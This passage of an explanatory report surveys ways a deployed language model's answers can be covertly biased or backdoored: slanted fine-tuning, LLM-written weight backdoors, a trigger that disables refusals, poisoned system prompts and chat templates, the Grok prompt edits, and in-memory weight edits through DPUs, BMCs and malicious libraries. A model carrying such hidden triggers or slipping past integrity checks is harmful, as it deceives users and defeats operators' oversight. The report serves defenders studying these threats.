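Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, retrained Llama-2-7b-chat, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, to be negative or positive about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. They compared five training methods in more than 1,000 evaluations. Three of the methods used the topic as the trigger, so anyone who asked about it would get a slanted reply. The other two also required particular words in the prompt. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, rated how negative the replies were, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13 on every topic.

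The most effective method trained the model on critical replies written by GPT-4, a more capable model. Its stronger version raised the average negativity score to 0.48 without lowering the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Negativity (0 to 1) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| After retraining with the most effective method | 0.48 | 0.46 |
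| The same, after removal with CROW | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| The same, with CleanGen running alongside | 0.13 | 0.46 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on replies from Llama itself worked only when every example was slanted. With up to half of the examples slanted, negativity stayed between 0.11 and 0.17, close to the original. With all of them slanted, it rose to 0.24 for abortion, 0.44 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI, and MMLU scores fell by 0.03 or 0.04. A 13-billion-weight version of the model showed the same pattern. Someone who retrains a copy on their own machines can slant every example, while poisoning a developer's training data usually gives control over only a small part of it.

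A strong slant sometimes came with serious damage to the model. The highest negativity score from any of the training methods was 0.61, but that model's MMLU score fell to 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. A developer who ran even a basic test before release would notice the drop.

None of the methods made the model much more positive. The best score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the original. Das and colleagues suggest that the model already favored all three topics and that it assigned lower probability to the positive training replies, which made them harder to learn. The measurement may also explain the small change, because the rating instructions defined 0 as "no negativity", so a neutral reply and a glowing one could get the same score. The study is therefore weak evidence that favorable slants are difficult to produce. Graf and colleagues did make small models favor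 one company over another by poisoning pretraining data.

Das and colleagues also tried to remove the slant without using knowledge of the trigger. One removal method, CROW, retrains the suspect model so that its internal values change more consistently from layer to layer. It removed the slant caused by ordinary fine-tuning but barely affected the slant caused by the most effective attack method, and it lowered the model's general knowledge in both cases. In one model slanted against Biden, negativity rose from 0.45 to 0.67.

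The other removal method, CleanGen, runs a clean model next to the suspect one. Where the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the clean model does, CleanGen uses the clean model's choice instead. This brought negativity back to normal without lowering MMLU scores, but keeping two models in memory roughly doubles the computing needed. The clean model in these tests was the unaltered original. A data center operator who still has the original could reload it, so after an intrusion, noticing that the file has changed matters more than removal.

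In the study's scenario, the attacker is not an intruder but the person who builds the slanted model and shares it on a public platform such as Hugging Face. The victim chooses to load the model because it does well on a standard test, and has no approved original to compare it with, whereas a developer whose model is hosted in a data center normally does.

### Language models as weight editors

Calculating an edit by hand takes expertise that few intruders have. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether a general-purpose language model could do it for them. Five language models received the weights of a small classifier and a plain-language description of the desired backdoor, which would make the classifier put any input with a certain mark into one chosen category. The language models received no examples from the classifier's task, and they could not run the classifier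 or calculate gradients, which training programs use to determine which way to adjust each weight.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three classifiers. Each one assigned every marked test input to the chosen category, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by at most 1.4 percentage points.

| Classifier | Total weights | Weights changed by GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy before and after | Editing models that succeeded |
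|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | About 235,000 | 6 | 94.99%, 94.99% | 5 of 5 |
| Photographs (ResNet-18) | 11.2 million | 83,407 | 91.96%, 90.53% | 4 of 5 |
| News articles (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 494 million | 119,300 | 94.79%, 94.50% | 1 of 5 |

The other four editing models failed on the news classifier, the only language model among the targets. Their backdoors worked on less than 4 percent of marked articles. Two of the editing models also reduced ordinary accuracy substantially, to 80.7 and 75.5 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed in June 2026, was among those that failed. Since the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded completely, the need for expertise may not protect larger models for long.

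The number of changed weights poorly predicted the effect. Tencent's Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights in the news classifier and produced no working backdoor. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planted one in the photograph classifier by changing 29,769 weights, far fewer than GPT-6 Astra changed, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 69.5 percent. A defender who compares two versions of a checkpoint therefore can't dismiss a small difference or treat a large one as proof of an effective attack.

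The experiment is far from biasing a chatbot, because the target models were small and the backdoors only had to change a choice among a few categories. Wang and colleagues lacked complete records of repeated attempts, so their results show that such edits are possible but not how often a request would succeed. They assume the attacker can already write to the weights before the model goes into use. They tested only edited models that loaded successfully, and did not test whether an integrity check would have stopped the files.

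Specialists already have more targeted methods. Wang and colleagues cite BadEdit, a 2024 method that plants a backdoor through model editing. They also describe Lazarus, which Microsoft Research published in November 2026. It reprograms a small number of mostly inactive neurons so that an AI agent takes malicious actions when it encounters a trigger.

### A small change to a very large model

Fogel and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from August 2026 with 176 billion weights. About 51 billion of these form a table of learned values, which the model looks up using the last few tokens of the text. A much smaller set controls how those values enter the rest of the computation. They retrained only this set, which contains 32.8 million weights, or 0.019 percent of the model. They wanted the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger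 was present and to refuse as usual otherwise.

The test requests came from two public collections and had been kept out of the training data. All the requests, with or without the trigger, also included wording meant to get around refusals.

| Model and prompt | Harmful replies, HarmBench (115 requests) | Harmful replies, AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
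| Original, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

These percentages exclude replies that agreed to help but contained nothing useful. The backdoor was far from perfectly reliable, but someone who knew the trigger could try again with another request. Ordinary users would have noticed little. On 100 factual questions without the trigger, the altered model answered 84 correctly and the original 87, a difference that could be due to chance.

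To find out how such a backdoor works, Fogel and colleagues built a model with only 14.2 million weights and the same kind of lookup memory. Its backdoor succeeded 96.6 percent of the time. When they replaced the memory's contribution around the trigger with the clean model's, success fell to 0.08 percent, even though the trigger was still in the input. A defender who inspected every part of that model except the memory would have found nothing wrong.

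An attack like this requires little data as well as little computing. At two bytes per weight, the changed weights in the large model take up about 66 megabytes, compared with some 350 gigabytes for the whole model. An intruder who prepared the change elsewhere would not have to upload the whole model, so limiting incoming traffic would be a poor defense.

Fogel and colleagues argue that their attack also needs less access than other checkpoint attacks, because operators may store lookup tables separately from the rest of the model, under weaker controls. This could be true of systems built that way, but in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next the weights they changed are part of the checkpoint, so an intruder would need the same write access as for any other edit.

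The experiment tested a backdoor that only switched off refusals, not one that slanted answers. It shows that retraining a tiny part of a very large model can cheaply implant a hidden behavior. A slant might be no harder to implant, but Das and colleagues' evidence on slant covers only models with up to 13 billion weights.

Fogel and colleagues state that they assume the altered file is accepted for loading, and they did not study how an attacker might get past a check. They built their own check, which compares each file with a list signed by the model's publisher. It accepted the original checkpoint and rejected the altered one.

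## Can answers be biased without touching the weights?

A check that compares a model's weight files with a signed list would still pass if an intruder had changed only the software around them. That software controls what text a model receives, which model handles a request, and what happens to the reply.

### The parts that shape an answer

The chat template is a short program, often packaged with the model, that combines the system prompt, any retrieved documents and the conversation so far into one string of text. It puts markers around each message so that the model can distinguish the operator's instructions from the user's words. It runs on every request, so it can also insert text that neither the operator nor the user wrote.

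An adapter is a small file of extra weights that specializes a model, for example for legal work. The server uses *W* + *BA* in place of the model's weight matrix *W*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as *W*. A 4,096 by 4,096 *W* holds 16.8 million weights. In a typical adapter, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 weights, or 0.8 percent as many. An adapter can do much of what brief retraining does, and it can easily hold a rank-one edit. The original checkpoint stays the same on disk, so its fingerprint still matches.

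| Part | What a change could do | Who can normally make one |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Slant every answer or suppress a topic | Product developers, database administrators |
| Chat template | Insert hidden instructions, always or only after certain words | Whoever packages the model, server engineers |
| Adapter | Slant answers as retraining would | Fine-tuning staff, release engineers |
| Retrieved documents | Supply false facts on particular questions | Authors of the documents, managers of the search index |
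| Choice of model version | Send users to an older, weaker or altered model | Release engineers, gateway administrators |
| Safety filters | Let harmful replies through, or block accurate ones | Safety staff, administrators |
| Code that returns the reply | Reword, shorten or add to a finished answer | Gateway developers, any relay company in between |

Altered documents are suited to biasing answers on a narrow topic. The search picks passages that resemble the question, so a false statement about one medicine mainly reaches people who ask about that medicine.

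Switching to an older version of the model may take only a one-line change in a settings file. If the company once approved that version, its signature is still valid, and a check of the files would find nothing wrong. Customers can't normally see which weights produced an answer. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of companies that relay requests to AI providers, cites several attempts to detect such substitutions from outside.

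A safety filter often gives each reply a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. An intruder who raised the threshold would let more harmful replies through. Lowering it for one subject would block replies about that subject, and users could easily mistake the refusals for caution.

Researchers have found services that tamper with replies on their way to the user. Many programmers connect to AI providers through a router, a service that forwards requests to one or more providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the whole conversation is unencrypted inside the router while it handles a request. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), Liu and colleagues examined 428 routers and found nine that inserted malicious tool calls, commands for the user's own software to carry out. These routers belong to outside companies,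 but a data center's own gateway usually has the same access.

### What an edited prompt can do

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, studied attackers who can already edit a system prompt. They count a replacement prompt *s*ᵖ as an attack if there is some set of user requests *x* for which the model's answer *f* always differs from its answer under the original prompt *s*ᵗ:

*f*(*s*ᵖ, *x*) ≠ *f*(*s*ᵗ, *x*) for every *x* in the set

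This definition is loose because the set may contain a single request, and a model that picks its tokens at random can give two different answers under the same prompt.

Guo and Cai's simplest attack is a direct order, such as telling the model to rate sentences more negatively. In a less obvious attack, the prompt includes worked examples that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. One example concludes that 10.22 is greater than 10.11 because 22 is greater than 11. A reviewer who checked only the answers would approve these examples, but a model that copied their reasoning would judge 7.18 to be greater than 7.8. Guo and Cai report that their attacks worked on mathematics, coding, logic and language tasks, even when users asked the model to reason step by step.

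### The Grok prompt change

The best-known real case involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI described an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts. xAI said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

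Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Journalists, courts and human rights groups dispute the claim. Newsday (2025) describes Grok raising it in exchanges about baseball, video games and the return of the HBO name. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok also raised it in response to a question about a baseball player's salary.

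The replies were so out of place that users noticed and shared screenshots. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and received an answer about South African farmers. Golbeck told reporters that someone had evidently "hard-coded" the response, since chatbot replies normally vary and these made nearly identical points. Golbeck also suspected that a mistake made the response appear more often than its author intended.

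The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it published its explanation late on May 15. It acknowledged that the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompts, and promised three controls:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
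- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

The statement did not name the person responsible, quote the new wording or explain how the change got past review. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* gives a version that Grok produced when asked, with an instruction to reflect the claim "even if the query is unrelated". That instruction would fit what users saw, but Grok may have made it up.

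xAI attributed the change to an employee and did not mention a break-in. The case is therefore good evidence of how far one edit to a prompt can reach, but it offers no evidence about whether an outsider could have made that edit.

An employee had made a similar change in February 2025, telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction in the prompt, which xAI had left publicly visible, and the company removed the instruction (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

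Publishing prompts helps only if the published text matches the text in use. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks after a code update that, according to KEYT, was active for 16 hours. xAI blamed several instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this line was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts, which staff updated by hand. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that only two of eight developers, xAI and Anthropic, published prompts for their leading models. Anthropic's published prompts covered its website and mobile apps but not the service that other companies build on.

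### A break-in that reached the prompts

Outsiders have also gained write access to system prompts. In February 2026, the security firm CodeWall used an AI agent to attack Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform. The agent started with no password, and CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says the agent had full read and write access to the platform's main database within two hours.

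According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the database held 95 system prompts and 3.68 million pieces of text for retrieval. A hostile intruder could have changed Lilli's instructions and the material it cites. The agent got in through a well-known type of flaw in the web application and did not need access to the model.

McKinsey said it fixed the problems within hours and that an outside investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed clients' data. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs its agent used, so other researchers can't fully check its account.

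### Backdoors in the chat template

Operators may read their system prompts regularly, but they tend to think of the chat template as just formatting. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of open-weight models. If the user's message contained a certain everyday phrase, the template put a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise it produced the same text as before.

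The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger phrase. The hidden instruction told the model to give wrong but plausible answers. Average accuracy was 89.6 percent with the original template and no trigger, and 14.8 percent with the altered template and the trigger. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the largest models, fell to 0.2 percent, while the Qwen models remained the most accurate, at 25.3 percent. The errors were easy to believe. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered a doctor instead of a priest.

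Without an active backdoor, accuracy changed by 1.7 percentage points on average, and by 6 points for GPT-OSS. The altered template produces identical text when the trigger is absent, so these differences must come from the trigger phrase itself or from chance.

In a second test, the hidden instruction made models include a link chosen by the attacker in their replies. On average they did so 90 percent of the time when the link was visible, 81 percent when it was in a part of the reply that browsers don't display, and 67 percent when they had to encode it. The abstract's figure of more than 80 percent doesn't hold for the encoded version.

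The method also worked on AI agents, though less consistently. On one benchmark, two models carried out the attacker's task in 61 and 69 percent of cases, and a third did so in 19 percent. In many of its failures, the third model ran out of tokens while reasoning or worked only on the user's task. Defenses against malicious text in users' messages or documents mostly made no difference, because the template adds its instruction separately. On another benchmark, one defense cut the attack's success rate on one model from 83 to 36 percent, but the model then failed every ordinary task.

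Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of the altered files to Hugging Face and recorded one completed scan, which raised no warning. The site's scanners check for malware and unsafe code, and the template contained only ordinary commands for handling text.

Comparing the template line by line with the publisher's original would reveal the addition. Fogel and colleagues warn that doing this across a public platform would cause many false alarms, since organizations often customize their templates for good reasons. A data center operator has an easier task because it can compare each template with the version its own staff approved.

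The study's attacker distributes altered model files and waits for someone to download them. An intruder with write access to a data center's servers could edit the template there without needing anyone to download a file.

### The NemoClaw flaw

Researchers at the security company Oasis did something close to this on a developer's computer. NVIDIA's NemoClaw tool runs an AI agent inside a sandbox that restricts the files and network connections the agent can use. The agent's model can run on the same computer through Ollama, a popular program for serving models.

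The model server Ollama does not require a password, but by default it accepts connections only from its own computer. Itach and Luz (2026), in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, found that NemoClaw opened Ollama to the whole network so that the sandbox could reach it. This also disabled a check on where requests came from, so a malicious web page in the developer's browser could send commands to Ollama.

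A planted system prompt had no effect because the agent sends its own, which takes precedence. Itach and Luz therefore altered the chat template to add an instruction to any system prompt the model received. The instruction lasted through later conversations, while the model's name, size and listed capabilities looked the same. In their demonstration, the agent's reply contained a marker they had chosen. This shows that they could control the model's input, but they did not measure how well the method could slant answers.

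NVIDIA patched the flaw on August 25, 2026. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and notes that NVIDIA listed version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed. The vulnerability record on stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) lists the integrity impact as "none", even though Itach and Luz had changed the model's replies. An operator searching such records for integrity threats would miss this flaw.

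A malicious web page probably couldn't reach a data center's inference servers this way, because nobody normally browses the web on them and they usually sit on a private network behind a gateway that checks accounts. But an intruder already inside that network might find a model server that accepts every connection without authentication. The intruder could then affect thousands of users, instead of one developer, by altering a single template.

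### Compared with tampering with weights

Editing a prompt takes only clear writing, and editing a template takes a little simple programming, so both are easier than retraining a model or calculating a weight edit. Training an adapter takes about as much skill as retraining the model but produces a much smaller file.

The AI Futures Project argues that the prompt is the easiest place to bias a model, while fine-tuning is slower but can produce a subtler bias. Grok's behavior in May 2025 supports the claim about prompts. The claim that fine-tuning can be subtler is less certain, because a capable model can follow a carefully worded instruction to be subtle. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more faithfully were also more vulnerable to altered templates, though they did not establish causation. A template can also stay inactive until its trigger appears, whereas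 a weight edit may affect answers on related subjects.

Changes to text are easier to discover than changes to weights, because a reviewer comparing two prompts can read an added sentence, whereas a list of changed weights doesn't reveal their effect. The review has to cover the final text that enters the model, since a template or a gateway can alter a prompt that looks correct in the database. Recording that text would expose changes to prompts, templates and retrieved documents, but it would also reduce users' privacy. It would not expose a malicious adapter, a switched model version, a weakened filter or a reply that someone reworded before it reached the user.

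## Can a model be altered in memory while it is running?

Checking weight files against a signed list protects only the copy on disk. Users get their answers from a copy in memory, and anyone who can write to that memory can change that copy while the file on disk still passes the check.

### The gap between checking and running

Typically, the serving program checks the model file, reads it into the server's main memory and copies the weights to the GPU. The GPU reads the weights for every token it generates, but normally no software checks them again. Checking before every reply would be impractical because software that computes a fingerprint at two gigabytes a second, for example, would need about three minutes for a 350-gigabyte model.

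An attacker can alter a model after it has passed its check and while the system is still relying on it, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A server could repeat the check every hour to limit how long an altered model could mislead people. But a repeated check only finds a change after it has happened, and an attacker who knew the schedule could restore the original values before each check.

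The security company Eclypsium studied this problem with NVIDIA in 2026. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium describing an "integrity gap between the trusted artifact that was loaded and the runtime state". The server also loads adapters and system prompts into memory, where rewriting a sentence of the prompt might be easier than calculating a change to the weights.

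Attestation, in which hardware signs evidence of the firmware and software a machine has loaded, has a similar limit. NVIDIA says it typically happens once, at startup, so it can't reveal later changes to memory.

### Which parts of a server can reach the memory

Several layers of software and hardware lie beneath a running model, and most of them can read or change its memory.

| Layer | How it could reach a running model | What an intruder needs first |
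|---|---|---|
| Serving program and its code libraries | They hold the weights as part of their normal work | A malicious library in the approved software |
| Operating system and GPU driver | They manage the memory of every program | Administrator's rights on the server |
| Hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones | It controls the memory of each virtual machine | Control of the cloud company's host software |
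| Startup firmware | It runs first and can alter the operating system as it loads | A way to rewrite the firmware or its settings |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | It can change firmware and control how the server starts | Access to the management network, plus a password or a flaw |
| Attached devices, such as network cards | They can read and write memory directly | Control of the device, with memory protection off |

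Devices attached to a server use direct memory access to copy data in and out of main memory without involving the main processor. Otherwise the processor would have to copy every incoming byte, which would slow the server down. One such device is the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system that handles the server's networking and storage. A hardware component called an IOMMU can restrict each device to the memory the operating system has assigned to it. With the IOMMU off, a device can usually reach all of main memory.

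Ordinary security software runs on the server's operating system and monitors events there, such as a program opening a file or connecting to the network. A DPU that writes to memory causes no such event. A hypervisor or altered firmware can act beneath the operating system and could also give it false information. The BMC has its own processor and software, so a security program on the main system doesn't monitor what happens inside it.

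*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target, so intruders don't have to go deeper. The lower layers appeal to attackers mainly because they are harder to monitor and a foothold there can survive reinstalling the operating system.

All these routes also require knowing what to write, which an attacker could work out beforehand on another copy of the model.

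### Stealthium's test with a malicious library

Stealthium, a company that sells GPU monitoring, tested the first route in the table. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes serving a small language model from an ordinary checkpoint and asking it the same question twice. Before the second answer, a malicious library imported by the program made a rank-one edit, like those of Meng and colleagues, directly in GPU memory. The second answer had a fundamentally different meaning, although the checkpoint on disk had not changed.

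During the edit, the library did not open a file, start another program or use the network, so security software that watches for those events had nothing to detect. The edit added some calculations to the many the GPU was already doing. Stojaczyk and Tinoco built a sensor that traces each piece of GPU work back to the code that requested it. They have a commercial interest in showing that other tools miss the attack, but their explanation fits how those tools work.

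The test used a tiny model with only a handful of questions and answers, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would bias a commercial chatbot. A large model's weights are spread over several GPUs, often in a compact number format, and an edit would have to account for both. This is probably a modest obstacle for a specialist, because the library runs inside the program that loaded the weights onto the GPUs.

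Attackers can realistically get a malicious library onto a server. Stojaczyk and Tinoco describe attackers compromising LiteLLM, a package for connecting to AI models, in March 2026, and Lightning, a package for training them, in April. The code planted in LiteLLM ran when Python started, while the code in Lightning ran when a program imported the package. Both stole credentials, but similar code inside a serving program could have altered a model's weights instead.

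### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA study

Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure* on October 29, 2026, after sharing the research exclusively with CNN, which reported it in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). According to Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), NVIDIA partnered with the company to demonstrate how an attack on AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

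The researchers used an NVIDIA computing platform. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the study, the attacker needs access to a DPU or a BMC, and certain security settings must be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

Press accounts describe two demonstrations:

- After the researchers remotely altered its weights, a model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan.
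- An altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical care immediately.

Eclypsium emphasizes that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing, according to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026). The minute presumably starts once the attacker controls the DPU and has prepared the edit. Gaining that control could take weeks. The speed of the edit itself isn't surprising, because a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each takes up about 34 megabytes, and the connections inside a modern server can move tens of gigabytes a second.

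The demonstrations show that someone who controls the right hardware can change a model's answers on subjects of their choice. It is less clear how well they could hide the change. Kalaycı writes that the Taiwan forecast rose significantly, but neither Kalaycı nor 何 gives the figures, names the model or describes how it performed on other questions. A model's forecasts also vary from one run to the next, so measuring a rise takes many repetitions. The model's performance on other questions matters because some of the strongest slants in Das and colleagues' tests came with obvious damage.

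Other parts of the report are arguments about what could happen. For example, Geller quotes a warning that a small change could bias a coding model "toward weakening certificate validation", which is how a program confirms that it has connected to the right server. Many attackers would value this more than a slanted forecast, since the flaw would end up in other people's software. It would also take a more complicated edit than changing one answer, because the model would still have to write working code.

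Eclypsium also argues that the attack is not specific to NVIDIA, which is plausible because servers from many makers have BMCs and use direct memory access. It adds that states such as China, Russia and the United States could use these methods against particular users, but this depends on whether an attacker can tell which server will answer a particular user.

According to Kalaycı, two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible and worth taking seriously. Their review supports the technical claims, though it is a less demanding test than repeating the study. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

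Eclypsium sells a platform that checks the firmware and hardware of AI data centers, so it benefits when operators worry about this kind of attack. NVIDIA's involvement makes the results more believable, since a chip maker has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own platform. But the two companies were already connected, as Eclypsium had announced in December 2025 that it had joined NVIDIA Inception, a program that supports startups (Eclypsium, 2025).

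### NVIDIA's reply

何 reports that an NVIDIA spokesperson responded that the industry already knows of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory access protections effectively block such attacks. This is consistent with the study, whose attack required certain protections to be off. Eclypsium argues that security controls work only as well as operators configure and use them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often data centers leave the protections off.

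Research on a different attack, which flips bits in GPU memory, gives one reason for concern. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reproduces a report that the IOMMU is off by default in a server's BIOS (startup firmware) settings. Defaults differ between manufacturers, and large cloud companies usually configure their own servers, so the report doesn't establish that the biggest AI data centers are exposed. A smaller operator that runs servers as delivered is more likely to be exposed.

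The reply also covers only part of the problem, because an IOMMU restricts attached devices but not the operating system, GPU driver and serving program, which need access to the weights to do their jobs. An IOMMU would not have stopped Stealthium's malicious library. Confidential computing is meant to shut out the operating system and the hypervisor as well, but a library inside the protected program would still have access to the weights.

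Press accounts mention a new NVIDIA security platform alongside the reply. This is probably the Open Agent Safety Platform, which NVIDIA described on September 28, 2026, as a reference for continuously monitoring AI agents in hardware. Such monitoring might detect an agent that starts to behave strangely, but a chatbot that gives a slightly higher forecast would be much harder to detect.

### Weaknesses in management controllers

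The Eclypsium study began with an attacker who already had access to a DPU or BMC. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* investigates how hard it is to take over a BMC. The company's offensive security team examined BMC firmware common in modern data center servers and, without access to the source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and developed nine working exploits.

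One of the flaws let an attacker take over the controller without logging in. Others required a login, but the team found ways to obtain usernames and passwords. The attacks were easier because the firmware lacked several of the protections against memory errors that modern operating systems normally include.

The researchers then used the BMC to gain control of the server's main operating system without a user account. Secure Boot, which lets only signed software start, was off on that machine, and the researchers confirmed that they could also turn it off through the BMC. They did not try to alter a model, but an intruder with this much control could install software that alters one.

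These results are also relevant to NVIDIA's reply to Eclypsium. A BMC can change a server's BIOS settings, which on many servers include the IOMMU. An intruder who controlled the BMC might be able to switch off the IOMMU's memory protection. NVIDIA doesn't report testing this, and the new setting would normally take effect only after a restart, which staff might notice. Still, an operator can't treat memory protection and BMC security as independent barriers.

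American Megatrends, which makes the firmware, developed patches and coordinated their release to its customers. The same firmware runs in many companies' servers, and each operator has to install the update. Switching to another supplier's firmware doesn't guarantee safety either. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced in September 2026 that the security company runZero had found critical flaws in the remote-management functions of OpenBMC, an open-source alternative. The flaws let attackers bypass the login or gain more privileges.

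An intruder usually has to reach the BMC over a network before using any of these flaws. NVIDIA advises operators to put BMCs on an isolated management network and never connect them to the internet. It also recommends installing updates promptly and logging changes to firmware, settings and logins. On a well-isolated network, the intruder would first need an administrator's account or control of a machine that staff use for maintenance. Many data centers fall short of this, and NVIDIA notes that BMCs often run outside the usual security monitoring.

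### Does a restart remove the change?

Reloading the model from a clean file removes a change made in memory, but the problem may remain, depending on how the attacker made the change.

If the attacker used a malicious library, the library is probably still on disk, so the server will import it again and the library can repeat the edit. If the attacker controls a DPU or BMC, they can wait for the model to load and then rewrite the values, which takes less than a minute according to Eclypsium. Restarting the main system doesn't necessarily restart a BMC.

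Reinstalling the operating system may not help either. In 2019 Eclypsium discovered a type of attack called Cloudborne, which puts malicious code in a BMC's firmware. The code can survive a reinstallation, a hypervisor reset and even the transfer of a rented server to a new customer, so an attacker could rent a machine, plant the code and give the machine back. Eclypsium has also argued that such a backdoor in NVIDIA's DGX servers, which are built for AI, could control the models on a server, their training data and their results.

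A restart works better on a machine that verifies each stage of its startup. Kicksecure's *Verified Boot* describes a chain in which trusted hardware checks the firmware, the firmware checks the program that loads the operating system, and so on. Startup stops if any check fails, so unauthorized software in those stages can't return after a reboot. But the chain usually ends with the operating system's own programs, so it may not cover the libraries that the serving program imports. NVIDIA's team also showed that a compromised BMC could switch off Secure Boot, an important part of this chain.

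Restarting a suspicious server too quickly can also destroy evidence. The altered weights may be the only record of what the attacker changed, and they are lost when the memory loses power. An operator could copy the memory first and compare it with the approved file, as long as the copying software doesn't rely on a part of the machine the intruder controls.

Training is an exception, because an altered value in memory would be saved in the next checkpoint, and restarting from that checkpoint would restore the change. Any fingerprint the developer took of the file would match, because the change happened before the file existed. Later training might gradually weaken the effect.

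### From one server to many

Unlike a change to a checkpoint, a change in memory affects only one running copy of the model, which may occupy several GPUs or a few servers. If a company ran 1,000 copies and its gateway distributed requests evenly, altering one copy would affect 0.1 percent of requests. Someone who asked ten separate questions would have about a 1 percent chance of reaching the altered copy, and would see a biased answer only if the question that reached it was about the subject the attacker had targeted.

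This makes tampering with a single server a poor way to influence the general public. It also makes it hard to target one user of a large shared service, because the attacker has to know or control which server handles the request. A government department or hospital that runs its own few servers is more vulnerable, since a single altered copy might answer a large share of its questions.

To reach thousands of servers, an attacker would need something the servers share. A malicious library could spread through the standard software package that an operator installs on every inference server. BMCs offer another route, because operators often buy servers in large batches with the same firmware and manage them over one network. NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can give an attacker lasting, hard-to-detect access to an entire fleet. The attacker would still have to get from one BMC to the next,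 and isolating the BMCs from each other would slow the attacker down.

An intruder with that much access could often overwrite the checkpoint instead, which takes one change rather than thousands. Altering memory makes more sense when the operator checks files carefully, or when the attacker wants the change to last only briefly, such as on the day of an election. The attacker could then restore the original weights and leave nothing unusual in the files or memory, although logs of network activity, device access or users' conversations might still record the attack.

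## Can another customer on the same hardware corrupt a model?

Most attacks on a running model require control of the server's software, firmware or attached devices. A co-tenant, who only shares the hardware, starts without that control. But researchers have shown that an ordinary program on certain NVIDIA workstation GPUs can corrupt other programs' data and take over the whole server. They found no such corruption on the data center GPUs they tested.

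### How Rowhammer works

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read any data, the chip activates the whole row that contains it. Each activation causes cells in neighboring rows to lose a little charge. The chip refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds or so, which is normally soon enough to preserve the data. But if a program activates one row thousands of times between two refreshes, a nearby cell may lose so much charge that its bit flips, an effect known as Rowhammer.

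Operating systems and GPU drivers stop programs from writing to each other's memory by controlling which addresses each program can use. Rowhammer gets around this because the attacker's program reads only its own addresses, but the damage occurs in a neighboring row of memory, which may belong to someone else.

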